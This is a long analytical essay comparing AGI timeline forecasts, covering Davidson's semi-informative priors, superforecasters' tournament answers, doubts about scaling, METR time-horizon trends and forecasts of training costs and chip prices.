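Someone who applied Laplace's rule to the record of failure alone would give AGI about a 42% chance of arriving by 2070, more than three times the 13% that superforecasters gave survey AGI.

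Laplace's rule has an obvious defect, which Tom Davidson points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. It implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly, so Davidson replaces the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, 1/N, based on experience with other technologies. In the simplest version, after n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is

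m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice for N is 300, which gives 48 ÷ 413, or about 12% by 2070. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. This is close to survey AGI, so it is reasonable to compare the 12% with the superforecasters' 13%.

The table applies the formula to several first-year chances. The last column counts only failures since 2000, a later starting point that Davidson also considers.

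| First-year chance | AGI by 2070, counting from 1956 | AGI by 2070, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 42% | 68% |
| 1 in 50 | 29% | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 28% |
| 1 in 300 | 12% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 4% |

Nearly all the scepticism comes from the chance of success assigned to the first year of research. If that chance is 1 in 300, the probability of success within the first 48 years is about 14%, and 66 years of failure lower the probability for the next 48 years only to 12%. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lower the 48-year probability from 98% to 42%. The record of failure therefore has a large effect only on someone who began by expecting quick success. Davidson similarly concludes that a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from believing, before any research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

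The record also does little to show that AGI is impossible. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that it is impossible and, if it is possible, a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year. After 66 years of failure, the probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 23%. It would rise to 94% if the forecaster used Laplace's rule for the case where AGI is possible, because that rule makes such a long run of failures very unlikely.

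### Which past cases count

Davidson chose 1 in 300 by looking at several reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. The last column of the table below shows the formula's result for each class's first-year chance, counting from 1956.

| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (conservative) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 12–29% |
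| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 23% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 20% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 17% |

Davidson listed 11 successful efforts in the first class, with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of successes makes research look easier than it is, so the conservative figure allows for this. The limit in the second row comes from a check on the method. If scientists were working on ten transformative technologies and each had a high annual chance of success, such technologies would appear far more often than they do. Davidson had the best data for mathematical conjectures but thought them the least relevant.

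Davidson calls all these arguments weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. A factor of three changes the 2070 figure to about 5% or 23%. The teams' summaries contain no calculation of this kind, and the reference class they chose, predictions of human-level AI, could not have given a useful rate. That class contains no successes because the first success would end the series, as was also true of powered flight until 1903.

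### Counting compute instead of years

Counting calendar years gives 1960 the same weight as 2020, although researchers had far more computing power in 2020. Davidson therefore tried a version in which each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system counts as one trial. This raised the central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%. A version that counted growth in researcher-years gave 8%.

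Davidson assumed that spending on a computation rose from $1 in 1956 to $4.6 million for training the language model GPT-3 in 2020, while the price of an operation fell by a factor of 10¹¹. On these figures, compute grew by almost 18 orders of magnitude in 64 years. If a developer spends $100 billion on one run by 2036 and prices fall another hundredfold, compute grows by another six orders in 16 years, which adds over a third as many trials as in the whole earlier period. If the developer spends $100 million instead, the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 11% rather than 20%. Part of the increase over the estimate that counts trials by calendar year comes from Davidson's decision to give half the weight in the compute version to a recent starting point.

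Davidson then combined the three ways of counting, giving an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. Karnofsky gives the resulting central estimates as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, and one XPT team quoted all three. Linear interpolation between the last two gives about 15% by 2070, again close to the superforecasters' 13%. But Karnofsky presented these figures as a guide to how much evidence one should demand before expecting AI soon, and after considering other evidence he put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%. He reasoned that AI has a short history and fast-growing investment, so its early arrival should not be too surprising.

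Epoch AI's review of published timelines found a similar gap, with models based on how AI development works, such as Cotra's, giving earlier dates than models based on historical rates. Davidson's framework deliberately leaves out evidence about how close current systems are to AGI. Someone who used its method with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, and counted only calendar years, would have lowered their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070 from 12% in 2022 to 11% in 2026, however much AI systems had improved.

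### What past failures are evidence of

Failed AI forecasts are better evidence of how reliable the forecasters are than of when AGI will arrive. If enthusiasts always predict AGI within 20 years, whether it is near or far, their prediction carries no information, and a listener should return to the estimate they had before hearing it. The prediction would justify a later estimate only if enthusiasts were more likely to predict AGI soon when it is far away than when it is near.

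People also predict dates that are too late. Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* cites powered flight and nuclear weapons. Some people expected each one decades too early, while others thought it was 50 years away just two years before it happened. Errors in both directions are a reason to use a wider range of dates, with more probability on both early and late ones.

Compute modellers reply more specifically that researchers in earlier decades lacked the necessary hardware. Davidson suggests counting from 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. Karnofsky notes that machine learning models have come within range of the size of insect brains only in the last decade or so. If AGI needs something closer to a human brain, the failures of the 1960s are very weak evidence about the 2030s. The reply is sound, but it changes the estimate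 much only for people who already think AGI is fairly easy. With a first-year chance of 1 in 50, starting the count in 2000 raises the 2070 figure from 29% to 40%, but with 1 in 300 it raises the figure by only about one percentage point. Only someone who accepts premise 1 has a reason to choose the higher chance.

Some compute-based forecasts have also failed. Muehlhauser found only three published forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate for the brain. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010. In Alexander's account, which the wiki page *Moore's Law* reproduces, computing power reached Moravec's projected level two years early. Moravec's estimate for the brain was a hundredth of Cotra's, but that difference delays the date by only a few years. Alexander suggests that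 Cotra could reply that Moravec overlooked training, which takes far more compute than running the finished system. Including training does improve the method, but Moravec's example is still a better objection to Cotra's 2040 forecast than any of Kurzweil's errors, because it shows that a modeller can get the hardware right and still miss the date through an omission nobody has noticed.

The superforecasters cannot have relied on the record of failure alone, because it implies later dates than they gave. Even Laplace's rule, applied in 2022, does not reach 50% until 2089, and starting from a first-year chance of 1 in 300 delays that to 2387. Their median for advanced AI was 2060. That target is easier than AGI, but their forecasts of whether Nick Bostrom would say AGI exists do not fit the formula either. A first-year chance low enough to match their 1% by 2030 gives only 9% by 2100, and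 they gave about 75%. Their answers imply an annual chance of about 0.1% before 2030, 1% from then until 2050 and over 2% afterwards. Davidson found a similar early rise in models where researchers must complete several steps before they can build AGI. The superforecasters probably thought that AI still lacked something important, which researchers would need decades to find.

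## Doubt that more compute will produce general intelligence

Hadshar groups most of the teams' doubts about a missing ingredient under the claim that scaling laws may not hold. This covers five arguments. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, may need a breakthrough before it can produce AGI. Training data may run out, or the data needed may never have existed. Skills that AI systems have one at a time may be hard to combine. The last few per cent of the problem may take most of the effort. Growth that looks exponential may be about to flatten. These arguments imply different changes to a compute model, and some have held up much better than others since 2022.

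### What the teams thought was missing

One team called current AI research "a dead end for AGI". Another thought AGI would need at least one paradigm shift, and probably a few, and that the timing of breakthroughs is extremely hard to predict. Some forecasters thought researchers would first have to understand and map human mental processes better. One rationale cited experts who saw fundamental limits in transformers, the network design behind modern language models. These experts thought that neither more compute and data nor "relatively easy algorithmic improvements" would remove those limits.

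The passages Hadshar quotes mostly cite experts' doubt that more compute will produce general intelligence, without naming an ability that scaling would fail to produce. A forecaster who cannot name the missing ability will find it hard to recognize when someone has developed it.

Other forecasters cited the scaling hypothesis, which holds that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs. Some pointed out that GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it, and expected larger models to gain more abilities in the same way. One forecaster, quoted by Hadshar from the question on human extinction, guessed that 5 to 15 more orders of magnitude of compute, or the equivalent in better algorithms, would produce AI that could speed up AI research. The largest training runs of 2022 used a few times 10²⁴ FLOP, so this guess implies roughly 10²⁹ to 10³⁹ FLOP, a range that includes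 Cotra's medians for short, medium and long horizons. Another team thought there were probably some bottlenecks that compute and data could not overcome, but warned that most of its members might be drastically underestimating AI. It also noted that researchers need not overcome every bottleneck for Bostrom to affirm this century that AGI exists.

Some teams had more specific doubts about data. "For most problems there won't be training data," one team wrote, because most human behaviour is not yet digitized. Another observed that AI systems performed well only where large, reliable data sets existed. This worry differs from running out of text, since a developer could have plenty of text but no record of how a good manager handles a dispute.

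Several teams doubted that one system could do many things well. One team cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that even the best systems were still highly specialized. The team supposed that an adversarial Turing test would expose this. Another team noted that passing all four tests for advanced AI is much harder than passing any one. If AI had an 80% chance of passing each test by some date and the four chances were independent, the chance of passing all four would be 41%. If the same general improvement let AI pass all of them, the chance could be close to 80%.

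The main evidence for the more optimistic view was Gato, a single network DeepMind released in 2022 that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. One team concluded that it had "already shown that unified AI on diverse tasks is possible". Gato showed that one network could learn many skills, but it learned most of its games and control tasks by imitating specialist systems, so it was weaker evidence that a general system could pick up new skills by itself.

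One team used the example of driverless cars to argue that the first 90% of such a problem takes about 10% of the work. One of its members expected the last 5% of AGI to be much harder than the first 95%. Another team suspected, based on the use of machine learning in materials science, that much recent progress had come from solving the easier problems.

The team that cited driverless cars also argued that earlier machine learning paradigms had greatly expanded capabilities and then reached their limits. Growth of this kind follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. The team wrote that during the exponential phase "it's impossible to determine where the inflection point will be".

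### What each doubt does to a compute model

The data argument is an objection to premise 3, that no other input runs short first. The other four are mainly objections to premise 1, that some affordable amount of compute is enough with known kinds of methods. The last-per-cent argument is also relevant to premise 4 if the remaining work is to make a trained system reliable enough to use.

Let F(x) be the share of the training-requirements distribution at or below x, excluding any probability that no affordable amount of compute is enough. A modeller can then include doubts about whether more compute will produce general intelligence in several ways.

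- **A higher requirement.** If the last few per cent multiply the compute needed by k, the probability by year t becomes F(E(t) ÷ k). A modeller who is merely less sure of the requirement would widen the distribution instead, which makes both very early and very late dates more likely.
- **No affordable amount is enough.** If this has probability z, the result is (1 − z) × F(E(t)).
- **A missing breakthrough.** If researchers have the same chance p of finding it each year, independently of compute, the probability is F(E(t)) × [1 − (1 − p)^(t − 2022)].
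- **A separate data limit.** The system arrives only when developers have both enough compute and enough training samples.

Cotra set z at 10% and thought 25% defensible. With z at 25%, the model gives 38% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Linear interpolation puts the 50% point at about 2072, compared with 2056 for Cotra's own figures. The gap is large because her 2020 curve rises slowly after 2050. With z at 50%, the model never passes 50%.

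The table applies three of these changes to Cotra's 2020 results. Each change is chosen to match the superforecasters' answer for 2050 on whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The forecasts have different targets, so the comparison is rough, but their shape is informative.

| Version | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| 60% chance that no affordable amount is enough | 4% | 20% | 35% |
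| One missing breakthrough, with a 1.8% chance each year | 1% | 20% | 66% |
| Requirement high enough to delay every date by 13 years | about 0% | 21% | 70% |
| Superforecasters on Bostrom's verdict | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |

The superforecasters cannot have thought that AGI was probably out of reach, because that belief would put the probability of AGI by 2100 about 40 percentage points below their forecast. A delay fits their forecast much better. It could come from the need for a breakthrough that has an even chance of arriving by 2060, or from a compute requirement roughly 2,000 to 50,000 times higher than Cotra's estimate.

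Both explanations fit the evidence about equally well but lead to different predictions. If AGI needs only more compute, capabilities should keep rising as effective compute grows. If it needs a new idea, some abilities should stay out of reach until researchers find it, and after that the compute model's earlier dates should apply.

By Cotra's own figures, a brain-sized network needs about 22 trillion training samples. That is 22 million years of experience at 32 seconds per sample, or 2.5 billion years if the network has to work for an hour before it gets feedback. Nobody has recordings on that scale, so long-horizon training depends on finding a way to generate that experience. Cotra expected data to matter most in the near term. In a passage Hadshar quotes, she wrote that her model probably overestimates the chance of TAI within a few years, when data sets, robustness testing or regulation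 could hold it back even if the compute is affordable.

### Data and generality since 2022

A shortage of text has not stopped language models from improving. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

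According to forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. That failure could explain the slow years, which on their own might have suggested a data limit. If a lack of data had been the cause, the later acceleration would be hard to explain unless OpenAI had found more data or a way to need less. The published results cover one company and one kind of text, so they provide little evidence about activities that nobody records.

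Reinforcement learning can partly make up for missing records of how people solve problems. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers still need problems and a reliable checker. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and their developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that mathematics and programming suit this method well, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

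The sceptics were therefore too pessimistic about data as a general limit, but they were right to expect uneven results. Some forecasters wrote that AI did well only where good data existed. That claim needs only a small revision, because AI now does best where good feedback exists.

The argument that skills would not combine has held up less well. A single general-purpose model can now write software, prove theorems, interpret images and hold long conversations. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. By that definition, he considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Its weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer mainly simple errors and made-up facts, but it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

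Mollick's definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, so it is much easier to meet than the survey's definition of AGI. It better fits the teams' discussion of whether one system could be broadly competent.

### Time horizons and the search for an S-curve

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the most widely used measure of progress on longer tasks. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to AI systems and estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted curve has the form

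p(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ]

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls. The 50% time horizon is h, the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the AI can run.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the time horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the doubling time had shortened again, to about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

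The growth rate is better established than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human times are least certain for the longest tasks. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

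Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it cannot explain the gains since March 2025, which were all above 30 minutes.

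None of this shows the flattening that the S-curve argument predicts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a logistic curve fits badly because there is no sign of a slowdown, and that small differences in the early data would imply very different ceilings. The XPT team said something similar about inflection points.

The mathematics explains why. A logistic curve with ceiling L, growth rate r and midpoint m is

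L ÷ [1 + e^(−r(t − m))]

Long before its midpoint, an S-curve is almost exactly L × e^(r(t − m)), where L is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and m is the midpoint. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by one doubling time leaves the early part of the curve unchanged, so forecasters cannot estimate either one from early data. But an S-curve offers only limited reassurance, because at the current pace a ceiling a thousand times higher takes only about three more years to approach. To justify a 2060 forecast with an S-curve, a forecaster needs a reason to think the ceiling is low, and the team gave none beyond the history of earlier methods.

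A more precise version of the argument applies only to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizeable share of their compute on reinforcement learning and could no longer increase that share quickly. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

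METR's data also bear on how long the last few per cent of reliability will take. If b equals 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. As long as b stays the same, the horizons at all levels of reliability grow at the same rate, and 99% follows 50% after 6.6 doublings, or two years at the current pace. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%, which supports this estimate over the view that the last few per cent take most of the work. It has not measured 99%, because that would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Driverless cars needed far more than 99% reliability, so the analogy with them may still hold for work in which rare failures are very serious.

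Very long tasks may also be easier than their length suggests. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026) had raised that guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because a new model had already reached about 12. METR's later figure of 27 hours comes from harder tasks, so it does not settle which guess was better.

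Cotra also argued that people can rarely split a one-hour debugging job but nearly always divide a years-long project into smaller tasks. If AI systems can divide long projects too, a system that reliably completes two weeks of work might manage projects of any size. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since people on large projects benefit from an understanding of the whole that they never write down.

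### More scale or new methods

Progress has been much faster than the superforecasters expected, but it does not show that scaling alone was enough. In 2022, scaling usually meant training a larger network on more text. The best models of 2026 also depend on reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, so a sceptic can argue that these methods were the missing breakthrough.

The compute models account for better methods through an algorithmic factor, A(t). A new method counts as a k-fold gain in A(t) if the old method could reach the same result with k times as much compute. It counts as a breakthrough in the sceptics' sense only if no affordable amount of compute would have made the old method work. Settling whether the methods of 2022 would have worked with more compute would take an enormous training run using them, which no company has a reason to pay for.

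The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's timing favours new methods, as does Greenblatt's observation that large increases in reinforcement learning, and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, had brought no very large jumps by August 2025. The faster improvement in pretraining since early 2026 looks more like evidence for scale, but gw attributes it to two years of accumulated research as well as a delayed increase in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise thinks some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier rather than from companies putting in more effort.

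DeepMind had already used reinforcement learning to train AlphaStar, one of Cotra's reference points, and the networks in reasoning models are still transformers. Premise 1 requires only known kinds of method, so it has held up better than the narrower claim that bigger language models would be enough. The experts who ruled out "relatively easy algorithmic improvements" would have to argue that reasoning models were a difficult improvement, even though these models arrived within about two years of the tournament.

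That short wait casts doubt on the superforecasters' dates even if the sceptics were right that AGI needed a breakthrough. At a 1.8% chance per year, the chance of finding one within two years is under 4%. If reasoning models were the only breakthrough missing, the compute model's dates now apply. If AGI needs several, finding one so quickly is a reason to expect the next one sooner. A forecaster who gave the 1.8% estimate as much weight as a record of one breakthrough in 55 years would now have two in 57 years, or 3.5% a year. At that rate, there is an even chance of another within 20 years, by about 2044.

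### The gap that remains in 2026

Critics now have better evidence than the teams had in 2022, because they can compare AI with people on real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They report that the best two met 65% of the requirements on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest leaders, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

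Models seem particularly weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, whose scepticism one XPT team had cited four years earlier, was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, as when a researcher chooses what to study next. If AGI depends on such choices, more compute may improve the parts of research that models already do well more than it improves this one.

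Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most quantitative case. He compared horizons inferred from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with figures OpenAI and Google had released on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the inferred horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend suggests.

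METR's own findings support part of this. Its tasks are less messy than most paid work. AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and also when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Its measurements of how long tasks take humans come from people new to the task, who are slower than staff familiar with a project.

Naam lists several objections to his comparison. The index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies that released data, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last objection could matter a great deal, because if more than a fifth of real requests are impossible at every length, no system can reach 80% success.

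Other evidence points to progress where the critics see a gap. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, as well as on coding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined research inside one of the leading companies. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Davidson thinks the result rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments will hold back AI research, but that a shortage could still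 do so later.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast AI is improving at messy work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although they started from very different horizons. If that also holds for work inside companies, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or a delay of about 18 months. If Naam is right that growth is slower, the delay is longer, but growth would have to be very slow to justify 2060. Starting from 12 minutes and doubling once a year, the 80% horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 2040. It would take until 2060 if the horizon doubled only once every two and a half years.

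## Forecasts of training cost, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency

The superforecasters also expected spending on AI to grow slowly and chip prices to fall slowly. This conflicts with premise 2 of the compute models, that spending keeps rising, chip prices keep falling and algorithms keep improving at the given rates. These forecasts are easier to check than doubts about deep learning, because FRI asked for numbers and dates in questions 45 to 48 of the tournament.

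Hadshar matched three of these questions to inputs in Cotra's model, using answers from 31 or 32 superforecasters. She inferred the rates of change in spending and chip prices from their forecasts for 2024 and 2050, and the rate for algorithmic efficiency from their forecasts for 2024 and 2030. The intervals in the table come from the group medians for the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Input | Superforecasters' median (90% interval) | Cotra | Later estimates |
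|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 ($10–70 million) | $1 billion in 2025 | Hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026 |
| Years for spending to double | 8.4 (6.7–11.2) | 2.5 | About 1 (2023–2026) |
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2023 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 4.1 (2.6–7.5) | 2.5 | About 3 |
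| Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 1.6 (1.5–3.4), image classification only | 2–3.5 | About 0.6 (2020–2025) |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Cotra about spending and chips but more optimistic about algorithms. The growth of spending explains more of the difference in the models' dates than any other input in the table.

### The largest training run

For question 45, FRI asked how much compute the largest AI experiment would use, measured in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. No separate forecast of this amount is needed in the compute models, because it can be calculated from spending and chip prices. The superforecasters' medians for those two inputs imply a largest experiment of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2050. With Cotra's inputs, a developer could afford the 2050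 amount by 2028.

The Metaculus question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* covers the same quantity. It resolved at 31,700 petaFLOPS-days for one date and 321,000 for a later one. The later figure is 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the superforecasters' medians imply for 2024, but their forecasts look much worse for later years.

Question 46 was about the cost of compute for the largest experiment. The superforecasters' medians were $35 million for 2024, $100 million for 2030 and about $300 million for 2050. The 2050 figure is calculated from the 8.4-year doubling time in the table, which is an average over the whole period. In these forecasts, the cost doubles about every four years until 2030 and every 12 or 13 years after that.

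Some participants expected far more. McCluskey's median was $300 million for 2024 and $12 billion for 2030. The AI experts started with a median of $10 billion but cut it to $180 million during the discussions, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. Only five to seven AI experts answered these questions, so a few people changing their minds could explain most of that drop.

### Why the teams expected little growth in spending

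Several teams thought costs had already stopped rising. One wrote that the largest training run had cost about $10 million for several years, citing AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM, Google's language model from 2022. Another noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, whereas the earlier trend implied a run of $200 million to $1.5 billion by 2021. The GPT-3 figure is an estimate by the cloud provider Lambda, according to *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024).

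The earlier trend came from a 2018 OpenAI analysis that found a doubling time of 3.6 months. One team cited a calculation that at this rate a run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies. This is a good argument against that rate, but it does not rule out slower exponential growth. If costs rise 2.4-fold a year, the cost of a run takes almost eight years to grow from $10 million to $10 billion and more than ten to reach $100 billion.

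Other forecasters expected cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of trained models to offset the growth in model size. One team thought this would make spending level off after 2030, or even fall. That would make sense if developers stopped once their systems reached a fixed level of ability, but a company trying to stay ahead of its rivals can spend the savings on a more capable system.

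The teams also discussed Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind described in 2022. DeepMind's results implied that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. One team concluded that a model with more than about 100 billion parameters would not have enough data to train well, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Another team was unsure why such a limit would last, since developers could also train on video and other kinds of data.

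Even in 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla results were weak evidence that spending on training would be low. DeepMind advised training smaller models on more text, but the extra text takes more compute, so a developer who followed this advice would not necessarily spend less. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, but the usual estimates of its training cost are about ten times Lambda's figure for GPT-3.

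Some reasons for expecting limited training costs depended on how companies would behave. One team thought the days of "easy money" might be over, because Meta and Google were cutting costs. Another suggested that researchers had been spending to show off and that their employers would soon come to their senses. The same team thought developers might build many small parts and coordinate them, which would keep each experiment cheap even if total spending rose a lot. It also noted general agreement that no experiment should run for more than a few months, which limits each experiment's cost unless developers can keep adding chips.

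The forecasters who expected higher spending pointed to competition between rich companies, and between the United States and China. They thought profits from AI would pay for larger projects, or that governments might fund one on the scale of the Manhattan Project. One forecast included the possibility that AI would cause explosive economic growth, so that developers could afford almost any sum.

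### Two ways to forecast spending

According to one team, forecasters disagreed mainly about method. The lower forecasts, including that team's median, were modest multiples of the cost of current projects. Forecasters with higher estimates followed Cotra in expecting spending to grow fast up to a limit set by the value of AI, the budgets of technology companies or the share of GDP that past megaprojects had taken.

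If the starting point was $10 million, the superforecasters' median forecasts were 3.5 times that amount for 2024, 10 times for 2030 and 30 times for 2050. A thirtyfold increase over 28 years is growth of only about 13% a year. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the same increase would take less than four years.

Cotra instead started from how much a company could raise for a project it thought might produce a transformative system. She estimated that a developer could spend $100 billion on the final training run in 2040. She assumed that a large technology company could borrow 10–50% of its market value, then close to $1 trillion, and that the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for that run, because the developer would also pay for staff, data and smaller experiments.

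This method estimates what a company could spend if it had a good enough reason, but gives little evidence about whether it will have one. Cotra assumed that developers would already be spending $1 billion on a training run in 2025 and would see a transformative system as a realistic prize. Sceptics who doubt premise 1 because they expect deep learning to stall will also expect investors to lose interest, which is a reason to forecast low spending. The teams' rationales mention disappointing profits and diminishing returns, but their main argument was that costs had recently been flat.

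When the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extrapolated the current trend. For training costs, however, extrapolation depended on which models a forecaster used to measure the trend. The trend from AlphaZero to PaLM showed no growth, while the trend in OpenAI's 2018 analysis implied growth that no company could afford.

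### What the largest runs have cost

The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar points out that GPT-4 had already passed this when the tournament closed on October 31, 2022, if it cost $50 million to train that August, as Epoch AI estimated. Another estimate put the cost at $43 million. Forecasters could not look this up, since OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, but the question covered unreleased models too. Cotra had allowed for these, guessing that the largest unreleased run was already two to eight times bigger than AlphaStar's. Some XPT forecasters also noted that the most expensive experiments might not be public, but they gave this as a reason for a lower forecast.

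Better data also showed that costs had been rising. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine and a half months. They counted energy and the share of the hardware's value that each training run used up. The figures are much higher if the hardware's full price is counted, which for GPT-4 would have been roughly $500 million.

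Using Epoch AI's data, Poleg finds that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost about $430–500 million, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That is more than the superforecasters' median forecast for 2050 and their 95th percentile for 2030, which was $250 million. Epoch AI's estimates are quite uncertain and do not cover every model, but a missing model could only raise the record.

Cotra's forecasts of training cost, by contrast, were too high. She expected a $1 billion run by 2025, but the data include no run that expensive in 2025. She had also thought it likely that someone would complete a run costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021, about twice what GPT-4 cost the following year. In 2022 she wrote that a fall in technology shares had made a $1 billion run by 2025 a little less likely.

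The superforecasters and Cotra misjudged the level of spending by similar factors. If the record training cost rose smoothly from GPT-4 to the 2026 record, it was about $150 million at the end of 2024 and $300 million at the end of 2025. By that estimate, the superforecasters' figure was about four times too low and Cotra's was about three times too high.

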